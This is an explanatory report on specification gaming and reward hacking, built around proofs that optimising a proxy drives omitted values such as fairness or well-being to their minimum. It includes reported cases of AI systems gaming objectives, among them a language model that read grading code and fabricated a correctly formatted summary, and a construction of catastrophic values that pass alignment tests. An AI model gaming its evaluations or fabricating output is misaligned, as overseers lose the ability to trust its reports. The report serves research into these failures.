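# Specification gaming under underspecified objectives: how optimisation sacrifices the values an objective leaves out

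## What an objective says and what it leaves out

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective a designer set without achieving the outcome they intended. It is part of a wider problem in machine learning, where an objective covers only some of what people care about and a system that scores very well on it may do badly on the rest. Fairness, privacy and honesty often suffer because designers seldom include them in the objective.

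### A lender's model

In a 2019 talk, Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, described how a bank might build a program to decide mortgage applications. The bank first gathers records of loans it has already granted. Each record contains what the bank knew about the applicant, perhaps including social-media data bought elsewhere, and whether the borrower repaid. The engineers then choose a quantity to minimise, the number of wrong predictions. A prediction is wrong if the model would refuse someone who would have repaid, or approve someone who would not. Finally, a search procedure looks through a huge space of possible models for the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the records, and the bank uses that model.

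The number of mistakes is the *objective*, the quantity that the engineers build the system to raise or lower. The search procedure is the *optimiser*. The objective here is also a *proxy*, a stand-in that captures only part of what the bank wants, which presumably includes profit, lawful conduct and a decent reputation. Suppose the bank would also object to refusing creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another. Equal treatment is then an *unstated value*, because the calculation doesn't include it. The bank could state it by adding a *constraint*, a condition that every acceptable model must meet whatever its score. For instance, it might require that the rates of wrongful refusal in the two groups differ by no more than one percentage point.

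### Two versions of the claim

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a comment on Edge.org by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, contains the best-known general statement of the problem. Russell described a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell likened this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The lender's objective depends only on the number of mistakes, but the *n* variables might also include the rate of wrongful refusals in each group and the amount of private information that an outsider could extract from the model.

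In 2020 Kearns and Roth made a similar claim about trained models in *Ethical Algorithm Design*. They wrote that optimising a model with very many adjustable numbers often results in "corner solutions", which are difficult to understand and may lack any property that was not asked for. Geometrically, the outcomes that the available resources allow can be drawn as a solid shape, the *feasible set*. The best point for a simple objective often lies at a corner of this shape, where some quantities have reached their highest or lowest possible values.

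Kearns and Roth say only that the designer has no guarantee about the leftover properties. This is almost a matter of logic, because a search that doesn't take a property into account cannot reliably produce it. Russell makes a stronger claim, predicting what values the leftover variables will take. His prediction needs an extra premise about how those variables are connected to the ones in the objective, and the word "often" leaves room for cases where that premise fails.

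### Indifference and competition

A value can be free in two ways. Under *indifference*, nothing in the objective pushes on the value, directly or indirectly, so chance or the habits of the optimiser settle it. Here is a case with two quantities, *x*, which the objective scores, and *y*, which it does not:

- Maximise *x*, where *x* and *y* can each lie anywhere from 0 to 10.
- Every pair with *x* = 10 is optimal, so (10, 0), (10, 3) and (10, 10) all tie.

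Under *competition*, the value uses up something that the objective could use:

- Maximise *x*, where neither quantity can fall below 0 and *x* + *y* cannot exceed 10.
- Only (10, 0) is optimal, because each unit left in *y* is a unit that *x* could have had.

In the first problem, the final value of *y* depends on the search method. A procedure that climbs uphill in small steps leaves *y* at its starting value, because changing *y* doesn't affect the score. The simplex method, a standard algorithm that moves from corner to corner of the feasible set, stops at *y* = 0 if it starts from (0, 0). In the second problem, any working optimiser drives *y* to zero, which is how Russell's extreme values arise.

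Even weak competition between *x* and *y* can drive *y* to zero. If the limit becomes *x* + 0.001*y* ≤ 10, and *y* can be at most 10, keeping *y* at its maximum reduces the largest possible *x* by only 0.01. The optimum is still (10, 0), because the objective has no term for *y* and so any gain in *x* outweighs any loss in *y*. Real training usually stops short of the exact optimum and may miss a gain this small, so weak competition can look like indifference in practice.

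The lender faces both situations. Two models could each make 80 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, all of them wrongful refusals. One splits the mistakes evenly between two groups of equal size, 40 and 40, while the other splits them 10 and 70. The objective scores these two models equally. If a third model makes 79 mistakes, split 5 and 74, the optimiser picks it over the even-handed model because it makes one fewer mistake per 1,000 applicants. Kearns likewise said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that when a rich model can reduce error by a small fraction of a percent through racial discrimination, the algorithm will do so.

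The literature does not always separate competition from indifference. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. They write that an objective focused on one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference over the others, and that the robot might then cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage". The reward omits the vase, but if the vase stands in the robot's path, going around it takes time, so this is a case of competition. A vase in the far corner would be a case of indifference, and would probably survive. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about omitted attributes in the competitive case.

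Optimisation can also improve a value the objective leaves out, when that value happens to depend on something the objective includes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on the Atari game Riverraid with a reward for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. They then checked the ordinary game score, which the reward did not include. Larger models generally earned more points, because a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints.

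### Specification gaming, reward hacking and underspecification

Later papers usually take their definition of specification gaming from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), as does the opening sentence above. In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. To rule this out, the designers would have had to add two conditions that a person stacking blocks by hand wouldn't think to mention: the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block.

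*Reward hacking* here means specification gaming in which the objective is a reward signal or an automatic score, such as points in a game or a set of software tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes much the same distinction. But Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, use the two terms interchangeably, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list reward gaming, reward overoptimisation and goal misgeneralisation as further synonyms or closely related terms. Amodei and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from side effects, such as the vase the robot breaks while successfully moving the box. Their example of reward hacking is a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no mess.

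Authors also disagree about whether the term applies after training. A forum post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, describes a narrow usage in which the behaviour must earn high reward under the function that trained the model. Under that usage, a finished model that cheats on a test is not reward hacking, because the test gives it no reward. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. This report follows the broader usage, so an automatic score counts as an objective whether or not it was used in training.

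By contrast, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls the solution to a problem *underspecified* if many distinct solutions solve it equally well, as happens with a system of equations that has more unknowns than independent equations. The lender's two models with 80 mistakes each are an example, and such equally accurate models can behave quite differently in use. Dharna and colleagues also write of an "underspecified reward", but they mean a reward that an agent can maximise by doing the wrong thing. In D'Amour and colleagues' sense, which is the one used here, a good model may well be among the top scorers, but the search cannot pick it out. With a hackable reward, the good behaviour can score lower than the bad.

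Training can consistently favour one of two answers even when the objective scores them equally. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument exactly the same reward. If the fabrication takes less effort to produce, training will tend to drift towards it, sacrificing honesty to save effort.

### Why no ill intent is needed

According to Kearns and Roth, most documented cases of algorithmic bias are unanticipated results of applying the standard tools of machine learning, and do not seem to come from bad intentions. Kearns imagines asking the designer of a lending model whether it systematically rejects creditworthy black applicants more often than creditworthy white ones, or whether it might leak private information about the people in the records. The designer would have to answer "I don't know". The designer understands every step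 of the procedure, but chose only the records and the objective and left the optimiser to find the model.

A system can game its objective without having anything like a motive. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition built on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters instead of advancing towards the game's real goal. The organisers' score rewarded kills, and the agents had no information that anyone disapproved. Krakovna and colleagues blame such exploits on the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. They add that a clever exploit is a good sign for a researcher who only wants to know how good an algorithm is.

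A system can also game an objective knowingly. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes language models that reason about how they will be evaluated and deliberately game the evaluation. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. It read the grading code, which checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary in the right format. This looks much more like cheating than anything the NetHack agents did, but specification gaming doesn't require a system to know that it is gaming the objective.

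### Missing, badly measured or wrongly weighted

An objective can be faulty because it omits something, measures something badly or gives something the wrong weight. The lender's objective has all three faults. It omits equal treatment. It measures creditworthiness badly, because the records cover only people to whom the bank has already lent, and nobody knows how the applicants it refused would have behaved. It also weights mistakes wrongly, counting a refusal of a good borrower and a default on a large mortgage as one mistake each, though they cost the bank very different amounts.

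Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks. A reward for managing an epidemic left out political cost. A traffic reward used average speed in place of average commuting time. Another traffic reward included lane changes but penalised them too lightly. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. By their classification, it fell in one of the four cases where only the weights were wrong, and in four of the five where the proxy used different quantities or measured only part of the road network. Nine hand-made examples cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that wrong weights alone are often a milder fault than wrong or missing quantities.

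*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a reward for each room.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
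| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores bedroom plus kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic plus bedroom outscores the kitchen alone |

It is safe in this sense to leave out one room of three but not two, and to get the weights moderately wrong but not badly wrong. The definition rules out competition but allows indifference. In the first row, no improvement on the proxy can make the house worse overall, but the robot still has no reason to clean the kitchen.

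How to fix an objective depends on what is wrong with it. Wrong weights can be changed, but a missing value first has to be defined precisely enough to compute. Differential privacy does this for privacy by setting a mathematical limit on what a result can reveal about any one person. Bad measurement is harder to fix within the objective. Kearns and Roth mention health systems that used medical costs as a proxy for severity of illness, although people with less access to care have lower costs when they are just as sick. Requiring equally accurate cost predictions for every group would not help those patients, because the model could meet that requirement and still rate them as healthier than they are.

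## How optimisation drives an omitted value to its limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that everything people value competes for the same limited resources. Russell's prediction of extreme values lacked this premise, and adding it turns the prediction into a theorem with a proof of a few lines. The theorem is relevant to a real system only to the extent that the premise is. Later authors have disputed some of its consequences and extended others.

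### The model

A person wants to improve the world but has to act through a machine. *L* numbers describe the state of the world, and each number, or *attribute*, measures something the person cares about. The person cannot tell the machine about all of them, because nobody can list everything they value. The model has four further parts:

- *True utility*, *U*(*s*), gives each state *s* a single score for everything the person cares about. It rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
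- The *resource constraint*, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, determines which states are affordable. *C* also rises with every attribute, so more of any good thing uses up more resources.
- *Lower bounds* fix the least that each attribute can be.
- The machine's *proxy* depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and it rises with each of those *J*.

All three functions are continuous, so a tiny change in the state never makes them jump. The feasible set contains every state that satisfies both the resource constraint and the lower bounds. The machine starts in this set and moves through it smoothly, and in the long run its proxy score approaches the highest score of any feasible state. The model assumes nothing else about the path it takes. The earlier problem of maximising *x* when *x* + *y* cannot exceed 10 is the smallest possible case, with *L* = 2 and *J* = 1.

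### Why omitted attributes end at their minimum

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into some final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the machine settles at a state where an omitted attribute, *k*, is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower *k* slightly. *C* rises with every attribute, so it falls when *k* falls, and this frees some resources.
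3. Spend those resources on a listed attribute, *j*. Because *C* is continuous, a small enough rise in *j* is affordable.
4. The proxy does not depend on *k*, so step 2 left it unchanged. It does depend on *j*, so step 3 raised it.
5. The new state is therefore feasible and has a higher proxy score. But the model requires the machine to settle at the highest proxy score, so the supposition in step 1 was false.

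As in the earlier case of weak competition, the machine will give up a large amount of *k* for even a tiny amount of *j*.

Because this argument does not refer to true utility, the theorem also covers a proxy that is merely correlated with what people want, as the philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Suppose people care only about *x*, and the machine maximises *y* because the two have tended to go together. If *x* and *y* draw on the same resources, maximising *y* takes *x* to its minimum, however strong the correlation was at the start.

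The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that *C* rises with every attribute. A reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS wrote that the strict-increase assumptions were "doing a lot of work". They guarantee that any state with high ad revenue and high community well-being has a feasible alternative with the same revenue, less well-being and resources to spare. That might be false on a real platform. If contented users come back more often and see more adverts, a platform cannot reach its highest revenue by making them miserable.

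The model also lets the machine adjust each attribute separately. Real systems choose among actions, most of which change many attributes at once. Finding an action that keeps the revenue but sacrifices the well-being may be hard for a weak system and easy for a strong one. Neth likewise accepts that a lack of control over the world might prevent the worst outcome, but thinks it unwise to count on this.

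### A recommender that gets better and then worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy.

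For simplicity, every lower bound in this example is 0. This keeps the example within the model, because an attribute's square increases with the attribute only from 0 upwards. The platform starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, at (3, 3, 6, 6), with the attributes in the order just given. One route from there to the highest proxy score is as follows.

| State | Proxy | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
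| (3, 3, 6, 6) | 6 | 18 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility climbs to its maximum and then falls well below its starting value. This happens because each attribute takes more resources to raise as it grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the true utility gained per unit of resources devoted to it, which here equals 1 divided by twice the attribute's current level. At the start, sensitivity is 1/6 for revenue and 1/12 for diversity, so resources do twice as much good when moved from diversity to revenue. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal. At (7, 7, 1, 1), sensitivity is 1/14 for revenue and 1/2 for diversity, so each unit of resources moved destroys seven times as much value as it creates.

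A designer who watched only the proxy would have no warning that true utility was falling. On this route, true utility drops below its starting value of 18 when the proxy reaches about 13.4, after the proxy has made nine-tenths of its total gain. Over the last 0.14 points of proxy gain, true utility falls by nearly 1.9 points.

The route affects the intermediate states but not the final one. The machine could first discard all the diversity and well-being, which would lower true utility to 6, and then build up revenue and engagement until true utility reached 14.1. On this route, it would never pass through the good state in the middle.

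Adding attributes to the proxy raises the final true utility, which is 10 when the proxy counts one attribute, 14.1 when it counts two, and 17.3 when it counts three. Even with only one attribute missing, the platform finishes slightly worse than it started. This loss depends on a good starting point, since a platform that began at (2, 2, 2, 2), with a true utility of 8, would gain from optimising any of these proxies.

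### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 1 establishes where the omitted attributes end up, but not whether the gains in the listed attributes are worth the sacrifice. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which they are not. Given any level of true utility, however low, and any attribute that a proxy omits, optimising the proxy will eventually bring true utility down to that level or lower if the attribute can fall far enough.

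Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds exactly when, for every value of *u*, the set of states that satisfy *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and have a true utility of at least *u* is *compact*. For a set of points in ordinary space, this means that the set includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity. The lower bounds play no part in this condition. Without them, the feasible states, those with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, stretch endlessly downwards because having less of everything is always feasible, while the states with a true utility of at least *u* stretch endlessly upwards. Only the overlap must be compact, so moving far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either infeasible or have a true utility below *u*.

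Neth gives an example where the condition fails. Let *x* + *y* be at most 5 and let true utility be *x* + 2*y*. Giving up one unit of *x* allows one more unit of *y*, which raises true utility by 1 every time the trade is repeated. The overlap therefore extends without limit towards very low *x* and very high *y*. A machine that maximises *y* alone also maximises true utility, so leaving *x* out does no harm.

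In the harmful cases, the trade-off between the attributes the objective includes and those it omits gets worse as optimisation continues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds under three conditions: the sensitivity of each attribute falls towards zero as that attribute grows, utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the cost of an extra unit never drops below some fixed positive amount. The first condition is plausible for many real values because diminishing returns are common. The second is a strong assumption, since it prevents the worth of one attribute from depending on the level of another.

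The proof that compactness leads to unlimited loss reuses the trade from Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that one state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states with a true utility of at least *u*. Shifting a little from that state's omitted attribute to a listed one raises the proxy score above that of any state with a true utility of at least *u*. A machine that keeps approaching the best overall proxy score must therefore eventually reach states with a true utility below *u* and stay there. This trade is possible only if the omitted attribute can still be lowered, which is why the theorem needs a low enough lower bound.

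The NeurIPS reviewer thought the result was close to a tautology when put in plain words: moving very far must do great damage unless one can move very far without doing great damage. That is a fair description of the logic, but the link to diminishing returns is useful because it gives people something to look for in a real case.

### What if the floor is high?

Neth has two objections to using compactness to argue against proxies. One is that Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and often it can't. His example has two attributes, such as happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). True utility is *x* + *y*, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. In the best feasible state, both attributes are about 3.32, for a total of 6.64.

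Suppose a machine now maximises *x* alone. It lowers *y* to 0, which lets *x* rise to about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. This is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a slight gain for someone who started at (2, 2), with a total of 4. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it is not enough to determine whether the machine harms or helps a person.

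The lower bound on *y* protects the person at (2, 2). If beauty could fall to −1, the machine would take it there and *x* would rise only to 4.29, for a total of 3.29. With a bound of −10, the total would be about −5.7. Happiness can never exceed 4.33 however much beauty the machine destroys, so nearly all of the further change is loss. Many real values have a floor. For instance, a bank cannot wrongly refuse more than all of the creditworthy applicants in a group. Whether that outcome is worse than the present one depends on current conditions and on how much people care about wrongful refusals.

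Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function that is bounded below, meaning there is a limit to how bad things can get. If utility never falls below some number *m*, every feasible state has a utility of at least *m*, so the overlap is the whole set of feasible states, which stretches to infinity. To show that this exclusion is unreasonable, he squeezes the utility in his example into the range between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function that keeps all states in the same order. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32) and the machine still ends up in the corner, but Theorem 2 no longer applies.

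The exclusion is unavoidable for a theorem that concludes that loss is unlimited, because utility with a floor cannot fall without limit. But people who worry about proxies usually want to know only whether they will end up worse off, and Neth proposes two conditions that address this directly.

Under *Minimal Balance*, every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. By Theorem 1, the machine's final state has every omitted attribute at its minimum, so it cannot be one of these best states. Minimal Balance establishes only that people could have done better. It holds in Neth's example for both starting points.

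*Actual Balance* is a stricter condition, which requires that some omitted attribute start above its minimum and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the start. Theorem 1 then implies that optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition holds for someone at (3, 3), because no state with *y* = 0 scores more than 4.25, but fails for someone at (2, 2). It also holds for the recommender that starts at 18, because no state without diversity scores more than 17.3.

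Neth also defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best possible true utility and the final true utility, and *actual proxy loss* is the gap between the starting and final true utility.

| Example | Start | Best possible | Final | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommender from (3, 3, 6, 6) | 18 | 20 | 14.14 | 5.86 | 3.86 |
| Happiness and beauty from (3, 3) | 6 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
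| Happiness and beauty from (2, 2) | 4 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

The ideal loss is the most utility that anyone should give up to learn the true utility and maximise it instead of the proxy. In the last row, the proxy is a poor substitute for true utility, but using it still improves on the status quo.

Both conditions also assume less about utility than compactness does. Rescaling utility can make compactness fail even if the order of states stays the same, as the S-shaped function showed. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance needs only a judgement about which states are best. This matters to anyone who doubts that a single number can measure how good the world is.

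Given Theorem 1, Actual Balance nearly assumes the conclusion that optimisation will eventually do harm, because it amounts to judging that a world without the omitted attribute would be worse than today's. The condition is still useful because people can make this judgement one case at a time. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. If no number of papers could make up for all of them being insignificant, and the department's present papers have some significance, then Actual Balance holds and the policy will eventually do harm. The condition is much less likely to hold where things are already going badly, and even a crude proxy may then be worth optimising.

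### Every attribute included, wrongly weighted

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that include every attribute people care about. Their *tradeoff proxy* rises with each attribute, as true utility does, but it may exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate.

A machine that maximises such a proxy always ends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. The frontier contains bad states as well as good ones. Cross and colleagues prove that if the feasible set is bounded, then for any point on the frontier, including the one people like least, some tradeoff proxy leads a sufficiently powerful optimiser there. Their example is a restaurant run by an agent with accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. An objective can rise with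 both and still be highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and customers are not satisfied at all.

The recommender example shows how the damage depends on the size of the error. Its frontier is the set of states whose squared values sum to 100, and true utility on that frontier ranges from 10 to 20.

- If the proxy gives revenue and engagement twice the weight of diversity and well-being, the machine ends near (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2). True utility is 19.0, a loss of 5% from the best possible.
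- If the proxy gives revenue ten times the weight of each of the others, the machine ends near (9.9, 1, 1, 1). True utility is 12.8, lower than the 14.1 from the proxy that ignored two attributes altogether.
- If the proxy is revenue plus one-fortieth of the sum of the other three squares, the machine ends at (10, 0, 0, 0). True utility is 10, the worst on the frontier, although this proxy rises with every attribute.

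So including every value does not guarantee a better result than leaving some out. But moderate errors in the weights do little harm here, which fits the milder results that Pan and colleagues found for most of their wrongly weighted rewards. The worst point on the frontier is also usually far from the worst feasible state. In the recommender, the state (0, 0, 0, 0) is feasible and has a true utility of 0, but no tradeoff proxy leads there. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if some feasible state is neither better nor worse across the board than any other. Cross and colleagues describe a diamond-shaped feasible set with two such points, but they call the condition "not terribly natural".

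### A test that misses the worst state

Cross and colleagues also suppose that researchers train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, then let it optimise the world with ever greater power. They ask whether an agent with disastrous values could pass the test.

The simplest case is a railway junction with two switches, which has four possible settings. People score three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and score the fourth 0 because it makes two trains collide. An agent might give the first three the same scores as people do but give the collision a score of 1. It would agree with people about three-quarters of the settings and still choose the collision. A yard with 20 switches has over a million settings, so an agent there could agree with people about all but one of them and still choose a collision.

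The *thin spike* extends this idea to a world that varies continuously. People score each state from 0 to 1, and the researchers draw states at random to compare their scores with the agent's. The agent passes if the chance of a disagreement larger than some tolerance is below some limit. To build an agent that passes and is nonetheless catastrophic, start with the human scores and make these changes:

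1. Trim the highest human scores slightly, by less than the tolerance, so that no ordinary state has a score of 1.
2. Find a state to which people give a score of 0, the worst there is.
3. Add a narrow spike around that state, so that the agent's score rises to exactly 1 at its tip.
4. Make the spike so narrow that random testing almost never lands on it.

(The full construction has a second, downward spike to keep the agent's scores on the same scale.) The worst state is now the only one with the top score, so an optimiser with enough power will end up there. The construction works for every human value function, every tolerance above zero and every limit above zero, so a stricter test of this kind can be passed by making the spike thinner.

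In a world with many dimensions, a spike doesn't have to be thin for random testing to miss it. If the state of the world consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, a spike that spans a tenth of each number's range takes up less than a billionth of the total volume, so testers who drew a million states at random would almost certainly miss it.

The result proves that at least one of the value functions that pass the test is catastrophic, not that training will produce such an agent. The human value function also passes, as do countless harmless variations on it. A function has to be wrong in a very specific way to agree with people almost everywhere and still give the worst state its highest score. Cross and colleagues say that their spike is not particularly natural, and that they expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

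Estimating the danger requires a probability for each value function that training might produce. Machine-learning models tend towards simple functions, which suggests giving simpler functions a higher probability. But Cross and colleagues note that the usual formal measure of simplicity depends on an arbitrary choice of reference computer, and that a suitable choice can make the probability of any given function as large or small as one likes. The proof does establish that agreement on randomly chosen states cannot by itself rule out catastrophe. Any assurance has to come from some further fact about how training works or how hard the system optimises.

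### Speed, probability and partial optimisation

All of these theorems describe what happens in the limit. Neth observes that they don't establish how fast a system approaches that limit without substantial assumptions about the path it takes. For example, the proofs hold whether true utility in the recommender peaks after a week or after a century.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the real goal. If such gaps are not too rare, optimising the measure can be counterproductive. The thin spike is an extreme case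 of a large but rare gap.

Earlier proofs of this kind had assumed that the gap was statistically independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They construct an example in which over-optimisation sets in at a rate inversely proportional to how heavy the tail of the gap is, meaning how common very large gaps are. The rate comes from this one example, and applying it to a deployed system would require knowing the distribution of the system's errors.

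On probability, the most ambitious attempt is by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They treat the true reward, the proxy and the environment as random, and calculate how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain if a highly capable agent is to stay above a safety threshold when it maximises that proxy. The minimum number of bits is the product of two factors:

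- The first factor is 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome, averaged over environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. If *p* is small, most safe outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to identify many of them.
- The second factor grows with the gap between the safety threshold and what an agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward. It is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome.

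The authors conclude that the total is prohibitive. They imagine that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Less extreme inputs give a much smaller total. If *p* is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and maximising an arbitrary reward achieves about 0.001, then the second factor is about 4 bits and the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Companies already use far more data than that to train reward models.

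The calculation also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, but someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that all have the same value. They argue that the bound would still be very large, but their argument relies on an extreme case in which all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same circumstances. The theorem shows what would make a safe proxy hard to specify, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular training method will produce an unsafe one.

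Real systems also stop short of the limit, so an omitted value may partly survive. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which workers neglect the tasks that their employer cannot easily measure. In their version, an AI agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and an evaluator scores only some of them. The agent has partly absorbed the designer's real goals, so it responds to those as well as to the score. Wang and Huang prove that no unscored dimension gets more effort than it should, but that every dimension gets some if the first bit of effort on each is productive enough.

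For example, suppose an agent divides 10 units of effort between two equally important dimensions, and the quality of each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split is 5 and 5, for a total quality of 4.47. If the agent gives equal weight to the evaluator's score and to the real goals, it spends 8 on the scored dimension and 2 on the unscored one, and total quality falls by only 5%, to 4.24. If the score has 90% of the weight, the unscored dimension gets 0.1, and total quality falls to 3.46. The model cannot predict how much weight the score will have in a given system. Wang and Huang propose estimating it by comparing how the system behaves with and without evaluation.

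A limited amount of optimisation can be better than none. Marklund and colleagues prove this in a result they call Goldilocks' Law. In their setting, a penalty keeps the agent close to a safe starting policy, which it chose without knowing anything about the environment or people's goals. However few bits of information a designer can supply, there is a proxy within that limit that, optimised to some level, is expected to make the agent do better than the starting policy. The proof assumes that some of the equally promising starting policies are actually better than others. On the route through the recommender's states, true utility is highest when the proxy is at 10 out of a possible 14.1, but a designer can work that out only by knowing the true utility. Goldilocks' Law also proves that a good stopping point exists without giving a way to find it.

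## When many models score the same

When an omitted value doesn't affect the score, many models can tie for the best score even if they differ greatly on that value. Which of these models a bank or hospital ends up with depends on training details that nobody chose with that value in mind.

### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a model predicts people's income next year from the income they state on a form and the income in their tax records. In the training data, both figures equal next year's income for everyone. The model multiplies each figure by a weight and adds the results. Because the two figures are equal, only the sum of the weights affects the prediction, and any two weights that sum to 1 fit the data perfectly.

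Then someone applies who states an income of 50 (in thousands) but has only 40 in the tax records.

| Weight on stated income | Weight on recorded income | Training error | Prediction for the new applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 70 |

Testing the models on records held back from training would not distinguish them, because the two figures agree there as well. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Here it always changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Training from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), while training from (0.8, −0.2) ends at (1, 0), a model that gives the tax records no weight and favours people who overstate their income.

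A real example from genetics is nearly this simple. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, so researchers who predict a trait from DNA usually keep only one variant from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models of eye pressure that differed in which variants they used. The models performed about equally well on British people like those in the training data. Their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and a model's performance on the British group barely predicted its performance on the others (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

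D'Amour and colleagues write *F*\* for the set of models that a training procedure could return and that have nearly the lowest expected error on data like the training data. Others call this a *Rashomon set*, after the Kurosawa film with four conflicting accounts of a killing. They call the existence of many such models *model multiplicity*. The size of the set depends on how much error above the lowest is allowed.

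### Retraining with a new seed

Nobody can list every member of *F*\* for a large neural network, but anyone who can afford to retrain can sample from it. Training involves chance, for example in the initial weights and the order of the data, and a number called the *random seed* fixes how the chance elements turn out. D'Amour and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Train the same model several times on the same data, changing only the seed or some similarly minor detail.
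2. Confirm that all the copies score about equally on ordinary held-out data.
3. Put every copy through *stress tests*, which examine something the ordinary score leaves out, such as accuracy on one group of people or on altered images.
4. Check whether the copies differ by more than sampling noise would explain, and whether the ordinary score predicts which copies do well.

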